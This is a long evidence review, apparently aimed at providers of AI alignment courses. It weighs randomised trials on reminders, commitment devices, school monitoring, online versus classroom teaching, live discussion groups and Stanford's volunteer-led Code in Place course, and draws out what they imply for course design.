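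A dashboard that shows learners their own progress is a more elaborate kind of reminder. Borrella and Ponce-Cueto (2025), in *Design Principles and Impact of a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, tested two versions in a 14-week MIT course on supply chain analytics with 8,745 learners. Both versions showed how many videos and problems a learner had completed, how much time they had spent and how much time remained. One version also gave advice on what to do next. Of the learners with access to that version, 18.1% paid for the certificate track, compared with 15.7% in both the group with the plain dashboard and the group with no dashboard.

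The advice did not measurably improve grades. Only learners who paid could take the graded tests, and their average grade was 37% with the advice and 39% without a dashboard. A certificate required 60%. This comparison is less reliable than the one for payment, because the advice changed who paid and may have drawn in weaker students. Still, a provider that sells certificates would gain more from this dashboard than one that wants people to learn. The median learner in every group spent about half an hour on the course, so most people left before they had much progress to chart.

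The pattern extends beyond open courses. *The Remarkable Unresponsiveness of College Students to Nudging* (Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2019) reports on five years of testing online exercises and text messages with nearly 25,000 students on three campuses. The students were largely unresponsive, though coaching, which takes up another person's time, led to some improvement.

### Commitments that bind

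A learner can ignore a reminder, but a commitment device makes a plan harder to break or penalizes breaking it. *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?* (Patterson, 2015) tested one in a nine-week open statistics course from Stanford. The study randomly assigned 657 learners, who had agreed to install software on their computers, to four groups. The first group could set a daily time limit in advance for distracting websites. The second saw a reminder after spending time on such sites. The third could block them for up to an hour when opening the course, and the fourth was a comparison group.

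Learners who could set the limits were 11 percentage points more likely to finish than the comparison group, a relative gain of 40%. They spent 5.5 more hours on the course and earned grades 0.29 standard deviations (SD) higher. The SD measures how widely scores spread, and researchers use it to compare effects across different tests. The reminders had no measurable effect. The blocking tool's effects were positive but too small to distinguish from chance.

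This is the best result for a cheap tool in any of these trials, but also one of the least certain. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 164 people, so 11 points is about 18 extra finishers, and the plausible range is roughly 1 to 21 points. Only 18% of the learners he approached took part, and people who install software to limit their own browsing probably know they procrastinate. The gains were largest among those whose background already suggested they would do well. The trial doesn't show that the same tool would work for everyone who signs up, or that most people would accept it.

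Deadlines are a simpler way to bind people. Patterson describes an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which students had three weeks to proofread several papers. Students who could set binding deadlines for themselves did better than those with a single deadline at the end, and those given evenly spaced deadlines by the researchers did best. It seems that people know they procrastinate but underestimate how much. A cohort course already imposes evenly spaced deadlines, because the group meets every week whether or not a participant has done the reading.

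People can also use money to commit themselves to a goal. Patterson cites a trial by Xavier Giné and colleagues in which smokers could deposit money and lose it if they later failed a nicotine test. The offer increased quitting. Some alignment programmes use refundable deposits on the same principle. But smokers who accept such an offer already want to quit, while someone who joins an introductory course may reasonably discover that the subject isn't for them.

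### Monitoring in Ecuador's schools

The learners in all these courses could leave whenever they liked. *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning* (Asanov, Asanov and colleagues, 2023) reports trials with students who had less choice. The trials involved over 45,000 high-school students in 1,151 schools in Ecuador, where the education ministry was introducing online lessons in statistics, entrepreneurship, Spanish and English. Most of the trials took place during the pandemic, when students worked from home.

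The researchers tried to influence students, teachers and whole schools. The table gives the average effect of each measure, in standard deviations (SDs). Study time combines minutes online, active days and lessons completed.

| Measure | Study time | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Students: lottery ticket for each lesson | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| Students: lottery ticket for lessons and good scores | +0.11 | −0.06 |
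| Students: encouraging messages on screen | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Students: study plan shared with family | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Students: teaming up with a classmate | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| Teachers: emails comparing their class with others | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Teachers: texts saying the ministry was monitoring them | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Teachers: encouraging emails | −0.04 | +0.05 |
| Schools: central monitoring, after 8 weeks | +0.21 | +0.11 |
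| Schools: central monitoring, after 11 weeks | +0.02 | +0.13 |

Only the lotteries' effects on study time and the effects of monitoring on knowledge were statistically significant at the 5% level. The lotteries cost $0.17 per student and increased time on the platform by over an hour, but students learned no more. Paying people to complete lessons may therefore improve a provider's completion rate without improving anything else.

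Under central monitoring, ministry staff received a weekly report on each school and could look up its progress at any time. In the other schools, only teachers saw the data, and only for their own classes. After eight weeks, students in monitored schools had completed about two more lessons than students in the other schools. In week nine, the ministry sent every school a formal letter urging it to finish the course, and the unmonitored schools caught up on study time. Their students still scored lower on the knowledge tests in week 11, perhaps because they had crammed. Monitoring cost less than 60 cents per student. The schools that benefited were those with below-average exam results.

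The threat of monitoring was not enough, since the texts told teachers that the ministry was watching but gave no one new information to act on, and if anything study time fell. The weekly reports went to people with authority over the schools. The low cost is therefore a little misleading, because the ministry, schools and teachers were already in place.

The largest difference in completion came when the ministry required students to complete the program to graduate. Under that rule, 82% of students in the comparison group finished every lesson, compared with 55% in the previous round, and the rate fell again once the ministry dropped the rule. The rule was not randomly assigned, and the rounds covered different regions at different stages of the pandemic, so some of the gap may have other causes. High completion also did not mean that students learned much, since the median student in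 the comparison groups answered only 22% to 44% of the test questions correctly.

### Why effects shrink at scale

Some of the early results were probably due to luck. Suppose a prompt raises completion from 10% to 10.3%, and researchers test it on two groups of 1,000. Chance alone will often produce a gap of a point or more, so the difference has to reach about 2.6 points to be statistically significant. Any trial of this size that finds a significant gain will therefore report at least 2.6 points, almost nine times the true effect. If journals and newspapers prefer significant gains, readers will see mostly these overstatements. A large trial with predictions registered in advance removes most of this error, so it reports a smaller effect even though the true effect was always small.

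Luck is probably only part of the explanation, because the learners also differ between trials. The 29% gain was among committed people with fluent English, who may have lacked only a plan. A plan doesn't solve the problem for people who signed up out of curiosity or can't follow the lectures. In a trial that covers everyone, the average effect includes the people a prompt helps, a much larger number it doesn't help, and some it puts off. In Ecuador, emails that compared classes seemed to help teachers whose classes were behind, but discouraged those whose classes were ahead.

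Results also depend on the course. A reminder adds little where the platform already sends several a week, and there is less room for improvement where most people finish anyway. Asanov and colleagues gave the second reason for some of their weak results, since the average student in the comparison group completed 23.6 of 27 lessons. They also cite evidence that prompts become less effective when they reach more people with less personal contact. A researcher who runs a pilot in her own course may answer questions and follow up with students who don't reply, without thinking of this as part of the treatment. When the treatment is extended to 247 courses, students get only the form.

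Providers should disregard the early gains if they were luck, but if the gains were real and local, a provider could still find a prompt that suits its own course. Reich told Young that he favours this kind of local adaptation. He thinks funders push researchers from pilots to ever larger trials of the same thing, when they should be asking what to change in each new place. His own data only partly support this, because the search for conditions under which the exercises worked produced one modest result, for learners in less developed countries.

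### Prompts and commitments in an alignment course

These trials give little support to an alignment provider that hopes to replace facilitators with automatic messages. Prompts cost so little that even a tiny gain might justify them, but staff who spend months refining reminder emails will probably never find out whether they helped. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 10.3%, a trial would need about 160,000 learners in each group, more than ten times as many as BlueDot Impact has ever trained.

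Very short courses may be an exception. The prompts in the 2020 trial increased activity for a week or two, which is too brief to help in a three-month course but would cover all of BlueDot's two-hour introduction or a five-day intensive. These trials did not include courses that short.

Prompts may also work better when they concern a fixed event. Elliott, McGroarty and Robertson, in *Using a volitional help sheet to increase university students' attendance*, gave students a sheet for linking situations that might tempt them to skip a lecture with ways of responding. The sheet raised attendance at on-campus lectures over an 11-week term. A cohort course could try the same sheet for weekly Zoom discussions, which, like lectures, have a set time, but a self-paced course has no sessions to attend.

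Binding commitments are more promising, and a provider of BlueDot's size could test them. If 60% of the people it admits normally finish, a gain as large as Patterson's would raise that to 71%, and a trial with about 300 people in each group would probably detect it. The provider could ask a random half of those admitted for a refundable deposit, or make attendance a condition of applying for its next course. It would have to count finishers among everyone it asked, including those who refused to pay and left. It should also test what people know at the end, given what happened with the lotteries in Ecuador.

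Central monitoring might suit the local groups that teach from BlueDot's curricula. With a weekly attendance report from each group, one staff member could see which groups were failing while there was still time to help them. But BlueDot can only offer volunteers advice, new materials or money, whereas Ecuador's ministry could give its schools orders. The report would be useful only if staff had time to read it and call the organisers.

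## Experiments that compare online with classroom teaching

The trials of prompts and deposits compared one version of an online course with another, so they don't show whether people learn less online than in a classroom. Economists have studied that question, mostly with their own students. Introductory economics is well suited to these experiments because large universities teach it to hundreds of people at once and give them all the same exam.

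Selection effects can bias comparisons between the grades of students who chose online courses and those who chose classroom courses. *Zooming to Class?* (Kofoed, Gebhart and colleagues, 2022) notes that students who choose online courses tend to be older, live farther from campus and work during term. In *Does Classroom Time Matter?* (2014), Joyce, Crockett and colleagues measured how much such differences can distort a result. They estimated the benefit of attending lectures in two ways, from a randomised trial and by comparing students who had chosen to attend more or less often. The estimate based on students' own choices was 2.5 times the estimate from the trial.

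In 2009, the US Department of Education reviewed the research and concluded that students did better online. *Is it Live or is it Internet?* (Figlio, Rush and Yin, 2011) found little in that review to support a decision about whole courses. Only 16 of the studies reviewed assigned students by simple randomisation, and they had 84 participants on average. Only two of those 16 used the same teacher for the online and classroom groups, and each compared a single 45-minute session.

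### Recorded lectures and blended courses

Figlio and colleagues ran a trial in 2007 in a microeconomics course that one instructor taught to about 1,600 students at a large, selective American university. The instructor offered to raise students' grades by half a letter if they agreed to be randomly assigned to live or online lectures, and 327 volunteered. The researchers assigned 112 to attend the lectures and 215 to watch recordings of them. Graduate students stood at the door to keep the online group out, and the live group could not access the recordings. Both groups had the same course website, office hours and multiple-choice exams.

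The live group averaged 79.9 out of 100 and the online group 78.5, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the online group happened to have earned better grades before the course. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, the gap grew to 2.5 points and was statistically significant. They call this modest evidence in favour of live teaching. Students in the live group attended fewer than half of the lectures on average, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of having access to live lectures than about the effect of attending them.

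A trial at the University of Connecticut, reported in *A Randomized Assessment of Online Learning* (Alpert, Couch and Harmon, 2016), found a larger loss. It randomly assigned 519 microeconomics students to classroom, blended or fully online teaching. The classroom format had one lecture and one discussion session, according to *Online, Blended and Classroom Teaching of Economics Principles* (Couch, Harmon and Alpert, 2014). The blended format put the lectures online but kept a weekly discussion with the instructor, and the fully online format had no classroom meetings. According to the University of Connecticut's *Professors Alpert, Couch and Harmon publish in the American Economic Review*, the fully online version followed best practice for online teaching, so careless design probably doesn't explain its results.

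Among students who finished the course, the online group scored 4.9 points lower on the final exam than the classroom group. The blended group scored 1.5 points lower, which could be chance. According to the online appendix by Alpert and colleagues, 35% of those who enrolled online left before the end, compared with just over 18% in each of the other formats. When the researchers included everyone they had originally assigned, apparently counting those who left as scoring zero, the online group scored 13.3 points lower than the classroom group, or about 10 points lower after adjustment for differences between the students. Roughly three-quarters of the 13.3 points came from people leaving, and the rest from lower scores among those who stayed.

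Most cohort courses in alignment resemble the blended format because they include weekly discussions. But BlueDot Impact's groups meet on Zoom, and video calls may not keep people involved as well as meeting in person does.

Other trials suggest that students can give up some classroom time and still learn almost as much. Joyce and colleagues randomly assigned 725 students at a large urban university to one or two classes a week, with the same online materials. Those with two classes scored 2.3 points higher out of 100. Ithaka S+R's *Interactive Learning Online at Public Universities* describes a trial in statistics courses at six institutions. Students who had about an hour of class a week plus online material did as well as those with three or four hours of class.

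### Live online classes at West Point

The trial most like an online cohort course took place at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. In autumn 2020, when the pandemic forced the academy to limit the number of people in each classroom, it randomly assigned students in a compulsory economics course to meet in person or online. Kofoed and colleagues compared 337 students online with 214 in person. Each of the 12 instructors taught in both formats, software marked the work, and everyone took the exams online.

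Online students earned final grades 0.215 SD lower than classroom students, or about 1.5 percentage points. A loss of that size would move a median student to about the 41st percentile. The gap seemed to narrow during the term and was no longer statistically significant on the final exam, so students may have been getting used to the format. The published figures imply a gap of 0.16 to 0.27 SD in Figlio and colleagues' trial and about 0.43 SD among students who finished in the Connecticut study.

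The online classes were also larger, averaging 17 students instead of 12. Using other studies of class size, Kofoed and colleagues estimated that the difference in size explained about 8% to 16% of the gap. In a survey after the course, online students rated their concentration about half a point lower on a five-point scale than classroom students did. They also felt less connected to their instructors and to one another, though they reported spending at least as much time preparing for class.

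West Point students could not quietly stop attending, because instructors reported attendance to commanding officers. The loss was therefore almost entirely in learning, without the extra dropout found in Connecticut. The instructors had little time to prepare for online teaching, and a course designed for Zoom might do better. Kofoed, Gebhart and colleagues (2024) caution in *Zooming to Class Slows Student Learning* against concluding that all online learning is harmful, because their online classes copied the classroom and left out features that only an online course can offer.

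Several randomised trials with engineering, pharmacy and medical students found no difference in learning between online and in-person lectures.

### Older students at a for-profit university

Most of the students in the economics trials were of ordinary college age. In *Virtual Classrooms* (2017), Bettinger, Fox and colleagues studied students with an average age of 31 at a large American for-profit university, which they identify as DeVry University in Education Next's *Promises and Pitfalls of Online Education*. Their data cover more than 230,000 students and 750 courses between 2009 and 2013. DeVry taught its courses both online and in person, with the same syllabus, textbook and tests, and with classes of about the same size. Online students watched standard videos and used discussion boards instead of meeting at a set time.

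DeVry's students chose their own format, so the researchers needed something that pushed students towards one format without affecting their grades in any other way. Economists call this an instrumental variable. Students who live far from campus have more reason to study online, but they may also differ in ability or motivation from those who live nearby. The researchers therefore combined distance with the fact that each campus offered a given course in person only in some terms.

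Suppose, using invented numbers, that in terms when a course runs only online, students who live near campus average 2.7 on a four-point grade scale and those who live far away average 2.6. The format can't explain this 0.1 gap, because everyone is online. In terms when the campus also offers the course, 30% of the nearby students switch to the classroom, none of the distant ones do, and the gap widens to 0.22. The extra 0.12 comes from the 30% who switched, so attending in person raises their grades by an average of 0.12 divided by 0.3, or 0.4 points.

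The calculation is wrong if something else widens the gap in the same terms, for instance if a campus offers a course whenever its nearby students are unusually keen on the subject. It also covers only students whose choice of format depends on having a class close by, so it gives no estimate for people who can study only online.

Taking a course online lowered students' grades in that course by an estimated third of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.4 grade points. It also lowered their grades in later courses by an eighth of a standard deviation and made them more than ten percentage points less likely to be enrolled a year later, when the average was 69%. That drop in enrollment is large for a single course, and these students were adults paying for their degrees.

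### Who loses and who gains

Access to live-streamed lectures helped some students in Geneva and harmed others. *Distance Learning in Higher Education* (Cacault, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,459 students at the University of Geneva, which streamed the lectures of eight compulsory courses in 2017. Some students had access to the stream every week, some never had it, and most had it in randomly chosen weeks. All of them could still attend in person. The professors matched each exam question to the week that covered it, so the researchers could see whether students did better or worse on material from weeks when they had access.

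Students used the stream only about 10% of the time they had it, and almost twice as often in bad weather as on ordinary days. On average, access had no detectable effect on exam results. The overall average chance of a correct answer was 55%. Access lowered that chance by about 2 percentage points among the fifth of students with the lowest school grades and raised it by about 2.5 points among the top fifth. Because few students used the stream in any given week, the estimated effects of watching it were about ten times as large as the effects of access, but very imprecise.

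Cacault and colleagues explain this by what each group would have done without the stream. Strong students would have stayed at home and read the textbook when the journey was unpleasant, so the stream gives them a lecture they would have missed. Weak students find it hard to learn alone and would have gone to class anyway, so the stream replaces the classroom lecture with a worse one. Photographs of the hall offer some support, since about six fewer people were in the room for every ten students who watched online, which suggests that the other four would have stayed away anyway. But the researchers couldn't tell from the photographs whether the missing students were weak or strong.

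Weaker students also lost more in other trials. The table shows the effect of online teaching on students with lower and higher prior grades or test scores.

| Trial | Outcome | Weaker students | Stronger students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figlio and colleagues | Exam score out of 100 | −4.1 (lower half) | −1.2 (upper half) |
| Kofoed and colleagues | Final grade, in SDs | −0.27 (lower half) | −0.15 (upper half) |
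| Cacault and colleagues | Chance of a correct answer, in percentage points | −1.9 (lowest fifth) | +2.5 (highest fifth) |

In the first two trials, the difference between weaker and stronger students could be due to chance. But Bettinger and colleagues also found larger losses among students with low earlier grades, and four studies with such different formats are unlikely to agree by chance.

Figlio and colleagues report an even larger gap for Hispanic students, who scored 11 points lower online. They suggest that recorded lectures may be harder to follow in a second language, which would matter to a provider that teaches people around the world in English. But only about eight Hispanic students were in the live group, so this result is little more than a reason for a provider to check its own data.

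### Georgia Tech's online master's degree

All of these studies followed people who had already enrolled somewhere. *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (Goodman, Melkers and Pallais, 2019) examines whether an online course reaches people who would otherwise not study. In 2014, Georgia Tech began teaching its master's degree in computer science online for about $7,000, compared with $45,000 on campus for students from other states. Online students take versions of the same courses, face the same grading standards and receive the same degree.

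The two versions attracted different people. The average online applicant was a 34-year-old American in mid-career, while the average campus applicant was a 24-year-old from abroad, recently out of college. Hardly anyone applied to both. Online applicants said they were attracted most by flexibility, such as not having to move or commute, and less by the low cost.

Goodman and colleagues used an arbitrary cutoff in the first admissions round to find out what applicants would have done without the online degree. The admissions officer read applications in order of undergraduate grades and stopped once he had found about 500 people to admit immediately. He happened to stop at an average of 3.26 out of 4, and later admitted some of the people below it. Applicants didn't know about this cutoff, and someone with a 3.25 is much like someone with a 3.27. Comparing people just above and just below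 the cutoff, a method economists call regression discontinuity, is therefore nearly as good as a randomised trial.

Applicants just above the line were about 20 percentage points more likely to get in and about 20 points more likely to enrol. Very few people in either group enrolled in any other programme, and those just below the line did so no more often than those just above it, so the online degree was not merely replacing other degrees. In a survey three and a half years later, almost three-quarters of applicants had done some informal training, such as open courses, but they had spent little time on it compared with a degree. Access to the online programme greatly increased their total hours of study.

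Of the students who began in 2014, 62% were still enrolled two years later, a far higher share than in almost any open course. These students had passed a selection process and were paying for a respected degree, so the figure doesn't show that online teaching by itself keeps students enrolled. They also had teaching assistants, who each looked after about 50 students. A BlueDot Teaching Fellow with five to ten groups of eight looks after 40 to 80.

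It is less clear how much the online students learned. When Georgia Tech had final exams marked by graders who didn't know which format a student had taken, the online students did slightly better than those on campus. But they may have known more at the start, and Goodman and colleagues had no earlier test to check this.

### Worse than a classroom, better than nothing

The Georgia Tech study and the classroom trials are compatible because they compare online courses with different alternatives. Suppose people score 40 on a test of AI safety if they take no course, 55 after an online course and 60 after the same course in a classroom. With these invented scores, the online course is five points worse than the classroom course and 15 points better than no course.

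The comparison with classroom teaching is relevant to people in Montréal or at MIT, who can join a local group. But the local group's facilitator may be less experienced than the online course's. People in a city with no local course can't choose a classroom, so the classroom's advantage is irrelevant to whether they should study online.

Without the course, that person might still learn some of the material, because much of the reading in alignment courses is freely available. A keen applicant who worked through some of it alone might score 50, and the course would then add five points instead of 15. The Georgia Tech survey suggests that most people without a place on a course study only a little by themselves, but those most likely to win a place may be exceptions. Even they may gain something from teaching, as the strong students in Geneva apparently did when they had a streamed lecture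 instead of a morning with the textbook.

An online course may also draw people away from local groups. In Geneva, about eight fewer people came to class for every 100 who had access to the stream. At that rate, a local group of twelve would lose about one member, but the rate could be much higher for an online evening course with well-known speakers.

A provider with a fixed budget also has to consider cost. With the invented scores, and learners who would otherwise do nothing, each classroom place adds 20 points and each online place adds 15, so a classroom place is better value only if it costs less than a third more than an online one. Volunteers with a free room may manage that, but a provider that has to rent space and pay staff in dozens of cities probably won't.

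BlueDot could use Georgia Tech's method to find out what its applicants would do if they weren't admitted. It could score applications, admit everyone above a fixed cutoff, and later ask people on both sides of the cutoff how much they had studied. Staff would have to avoid making exceptions for promising applicants just below the cutoff, or record every one they made.

### From undergraduates to adult volunteers

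People who apply to alignment courses are mostly adults, and many already have degrees. Age alone doesn't seem to protect people from doing worse online, since DeVry's students were 31 on average and lost more by studying online than the younger students at West Point. But DeVry admits almost anyone, and the results split by students' earlier grades suggest that well-prepared people lose less. Georgia Tech's online students, who were older and highly educated, did at least as well as those on campus.

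However, how well prepared a student is depends on the course. Even the weaker half of the West Point students had won places at a selective academy. A lawyer with two degrees may be a strong student in a course on AI policy but a weak one in *Technical AI Safety*, where most of the class already knows how developers train language models. Providers of online technical courses should therefore give more weight to applicants' knowledge of machine learning than to their general education.

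Volunteers can also leave at any time, so dropout is a greater risk for them than for West Point's students. Dropout accounted for most of the online group's disadvantage in Connecticut.

The subject matter also differs. Most of these trials tested what students remembered from lectures, often with multiple-choice questions, while alignment courses rely on discussion and are meant to improve judgement. Figlio and colleagues thought that being in the room might matter less in introductory economics than in classes where students participate more. Cacault and colleagues suggested that in small classes the strongest students may gain most from talking to a teacher, which would reverse the pattern they found. The closest evidence comes from the small classes at West Point, where the stronger half of students seemed to do slightly worse online, though the difference could be due to chance.

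A reasonable guess is that a well-prepared adult who attends a live online group will learn slightly less than in an equally good classroom, by between 0 and 0.2 standard deviations. Someone who finds the material difficult will probably lose more and is also more likely to drop out.

A provider could test this guess in cities where it has many applicants. It could randomly assign people to meet in a room or on Zoom, with the same readings and facilitators, and test everyone at the end, including those who dropped out. It would need about 400 people in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 SD, plus somewhat more because members of a discussion group influence one another's results.

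## Live sessions, facilitators and fellow learners

In the University of Connecticut's trial, students who watched lectures online but met for a weekly discussion dropped out about half as often as students with no meetings, and about as often as students in the classroom. This trial is the best evidence of those described above that a weekly meeting keeps people in a course. But the meeting did several things at once. It set a schedule, brought students together with a teacher and one another, and may have made them feel obliged to attend because somebody expected them.

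Alignment training providers need to know which of these features matter, because some cost far more than others. Weekly deadlines are almost free, but a facilitator for every eight people is expensive and hard to find.

### Live and recorded teaching

Several reviews pool studies that compare live online teaching with online courses that people take in their own time, usually from recordings. The newest, *Synchronous online learning supports cognitive and affective outcomes* (Gegenfurtner, Alijagic and colleagues, 2026), includes only randomised trials. In ten comparisons with 1,075 learners, those taught live scored 0.25 SD higher on average. The difference was 0.41 SD on knowledge tests but only 0.02 SD on practical skills tests. The learners were about 35 years old on average, and some were therapists or pharmacy staff, so they resemble alignment applicants more closely than undergraduates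 do.

The 95% confidence interval that Gegenfurtner and colleagues give for the estimate of 0.25, 0.24 to 0.27, is too narrow, apparently because they treated each learner as a separate study. With 1,075 learners, sampling error alone would give a range of about 0.13 to 0.37, and disagreement between the studies widens it further. Across the whole review, which also compares live online teaching with classrooms and with no training, effects on learning ran from −0.54 to +4.27 SD. A gain of more than four standard deviations would put the average learner above practically everyone in the comparison group, so at least one study is probably flawed. The review also finds live online teaching 0.19 SD better than the classroom, while the West Point trial found it about 0.2 SD worse.

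An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Synchronous Online Learning* (Martin, Sun and colleagues, 2021), found a gain of 0.37 SD for live teaching over recorded teaching in seven studies, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.68. Only three of the seven assigned learners randomly, and the gain was significantly smaller in those three. Courses shorter than a semester showed larger gains than longer ones, which is mildly encouraging for a five-week course. But the pattern of results suggested that some studies with disappointing findings were never published.

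Other reviews find no advantage for live teaching. Zeng and Luo pooled 14 studies and found that recorded teaching was ahead by a trivial amount. Martin and colleagues also summarise two older reviews. Bernard and colleagues (2004) compared distance education of every kind with classroom teaching. Distance students did slightly better than classroom students if they worked in their own time (0.05 SD) and slightly worse if they were taught live (−0.10 SD). Means and colleagues (2013) found that live contact made no significant difference to how well online courses worked. Evidence across the whole field is mixed, and a 2026 review of live online teaching listed by Oregon State Ecampus is subtitled "Elusive evidence and mixed results".

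Live teaching probably adds between 0 and 0.3 SD to what people learn from an online course. These reviews pool test scores and attitudes, but not completion. The Connecticut trial suggests that live sessions may do more to keep people in a course than to raise the scores of those who stay.

### Code in Place

The closest parallel to a very large alignment course is Code in Place, a free introduction to programming from Stanford University. Chris Piech, Mehran Sahami and colleagues started it in spring 2020, during the first pandemic lockdowns, and taught half of Stanford's introductory course in five weeks. Each week, students watched three hours of lectures and met online for an hour with about ten other students and a volunteer "section leader". The first run had 10,428 students and 908 section leaders (Sahami, 2021, *Scaling Introductory Programming Courses*). The course was still recruiting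 both in 2026, according to *Code in Place*, a notice from the American science society SACNAS.

Within seven days, more than 1,000 people applied to lead sections. Applicants had to give advice on debugging a Python program and record themselves teaching for five minutes. Those selected had two and a half hours of live training: half an hour with the course instructors, an hour before their first section and another hour after it. They trained in groups of 20, each under a "teaching leader", in the same format as the sections they would lead.

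Few of the volunteers were experienced teachers. *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers’ Uptake of Student Ideas?* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 section leaders as mostly young professionals in the technology industry, with an average age of about 30. Four in five were leading a section for the first time.

The volunteers were nonetheless reliable. *Code in Place* (Piech, Malik and colleagues, 2021) reports that 99% of the 2020 volunteers taught to the end. The next year's records are a little worse. Demszky and colleagues studied 918 section leaders, of whom 38 missed their first section. The number with usable recordings fell from 880 in the first week to 687 in the fifth, though some of the missing volunteers may only have switched to another video platform.

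In 2020, 56% of Code in Place students submitted every programming assignment. Sahami compares this with about 5% for a typical open course, but this comparison is too favourable to Code in Place. About 50,000 people started an application, 20,000 completed it and 10,000 got a place. The form asked about their background, reasons and available time, so those who completed it had already passed the stage at which many people who register for open courses drop out.

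About 12% of the people who started the application form finished the course. That figure is unfairly low, because half of those who completed the form never got a place. If Stanford had admitted all 20,000 of them and they had finished at the same rate as the people it did admit, the figure would have been 22%. That is still four or five times the typical rate, rather than eleven times.

Later results vary. In 2021 the assignments were optional, and students completed on average 71% of the first, 54% of the second and 34% of the third, so at most about a third of students completed all three. More recently, Stanford Digital Education put completion at 65%. Stricter admission may explain part of the recovery, since by 2023 applicants had to complete several lessons and assignments before joining.

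### Trials with the volunteers

Stanford researchers have used Code in Place to test ways of improving or adding to the volunteers' teaching. Students in every trial group had a section leader, so the results don't measure what a section leader adds.

In 2021, Demszky and colleagues tested automated feedback from software that transcribed each section and counted how often the leader built on something a student had said. If a student says "I added 30 to 70", "Where did the 70 come from?" counts and "Okay" does not. All leaders could find their results on the course website, but a random half also got a weekly email with a link. Of the leaders who got the email, 71% looked at the feedback before a later section, compared with 18% of the others.

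The emails led section leaders to build on students' ideas 7% more often. Among those who looked at the feedback because of the email, the estimated increase was 13%. Their students completed about 56% of the second assignment instead of 53%, but chance could explain the difference. The feedback had no detectable effect on the third assignment or on attendance. It cost about a dollar per session, so even a small benefit might justify it.

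Section leaders also did about 80% of the talking in the recordings, and the feedback did not significantly change this. That share may be acceptable in a programming class, where the leader has a method to explain. But participants in an alignment course are supposed to work through arguments themselves, and a two-hour discussion in which a new facilitator talks for 96 minutes is largely a lecture.

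A second feedback trial, in 2023, involved 583 volunteers and 8,254 students. Half of the volunteers could choose which teaching skill their feedback covered, and the rest got the same mix of topics without a choice. *Does Increased Choice over Learning Topic Improve the Effectiveness of Automated Feedback* (2025) reports that students whose volunteers had a choice attended an average of 0.11 more of the five sessions after the first week than the other students, who averaged 3.6. Choice did not significantly change assignment completion or the volunteers' measured teaching. The researchers had not expected the gain in attendance, and it may have been due to chance. Only 43% of the volunteers completed any of the optional training modules, so a provider that thinks training is essential should make it compulsory.

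The largest reported benefit comes from one-to-one help. *TeachNow* (Malik, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for volunteers who have twenty minutes to spare. The volunteer presses a button, and the software offers help to students who are working on an assignment at that moment, one after another, until someone accepts. The two then talk by video and look at the student's code together. In a run with 9,000 students and 600 volunteers, 102 volunteers tried it and gave 375 students a total of 205 hours of help.

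For two weeks, only a random 35% of students could receive these offers. Malik and colleagues compared students who had accepted help with similar students from the other 65%, rather than comparing the two random groups in full, which could have been a clean trial. They report that a single session raised retention by almost 15%. However, students accepted only about 24% of offers. Those willing to join a video call with a stranger were probably more committed than those who declined, and the comparison group included both kinds of student.

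Malik and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because the two groups had made equal progress before the session. This is weak evidence, since they chose the comparison students for having made equal progress. It would be fairer to compare everyone who was offered help with people who would have been offered it. If help raised retention by 15 percentage points among the 24% who accepted, retention would rise by less than four points among everyone who was offered help.

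The system did make good use of volunteers' time. When volunteers could not find a student to help, most went offline instead of answering questions on the course forum. An alignment researcher who can't commit to five weekly discussions might still give twenty minutes on a free afternoon. Stanford also tried a chatbot. According to *The GPT Surprise* (2024), it reduced engagement in the course but raised exam scores among the students who used it.

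### When learners choose their format

For alignment providers that run both cohort and self-paced versions of a course, simply comparing completion rates from their own records would give a misleading estimate of the value of live groups, because learners choose their format.

Suppose 1,000 people want to learn about alignment. Of these, 400 have firm plans and free evenings, and 70% of them will finish any course they join. The other 600 are mildly curious, and 10% of them will finish. In this example, the format doesn't affect whether anyone finishes, but people with firm plans tend to choose the cohort course because it requires a commitment they are willing to make.

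| Learners | Choose cohort course | Finish | Choose self-paced course | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm plans | 300 | 210 | 100 | 70 |
| Mildly curious | 100 | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| All | 400 | 220 (55%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |

The cohort course appears nearly three times as good at keeping people, but everyone who stayed would have stayed anyway. If the provider closed the self-paced version and moved everyone into groups, completion would be 34%, not 55%, and the provider would need 125 facilitators instead of 50.

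Adjusting for age, education and stated intentions would remove some of the bias. But two people with the same degree who both say they intend to finish may differ in how many evenings they have free, and few application forms record that well. Assigning places by lottery would be better. Stanford had twice as many complete applications as places in 2020, so it could have filled some places this way and offered the applicants who lost the same lectures and assignments without a section.

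### Schedule, facilitator, peers and obligation

Even randomly assigning people to the two formats would measure only the combined effect of everything in a cohort course. There is less evidence on the separate parts, and it comes from quite different settings.

A schedule seems to help by itself. In the proofreading experiment described earlier, students had no group to meet, and those with evenly spaced deadlines did better than those with one deadline at the end. A self-paced alignment course could copy this by opening on a fixed date and closing each unit after a week. Such a course would lose some people who can't keep to the dates, and flexibility is a large part of online study's appeal.

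It is harder to make learners feel obligated to continue without another person involved. Sahami attributes Code in Place's high completion to a sense of responsibility among students and volunteers. In the 2020 trial across 247 open courses, students who chose someone to hold them accountable were more active at first, but the effect faded. A friend may never ask about the course again, whereas a facilitator who runs a live session every week will notice when a learner is absent.

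The evidence on peers looks better, but much of it may reflect selection, since learners who write often in a forum may have been keener from the start. Loh, Martins van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting social interactions to improve MOOC participants' learning outcomes*, reviewed 20 studies of forums, learning groups and one-to-one contact between learners in open courses. They found clear positive effects across the studies but called for more experiments to establish that the interaction caused them. In a randomized experiment in Ecuador, teaming up with a classmate had no significant effect on study time or knowledge.

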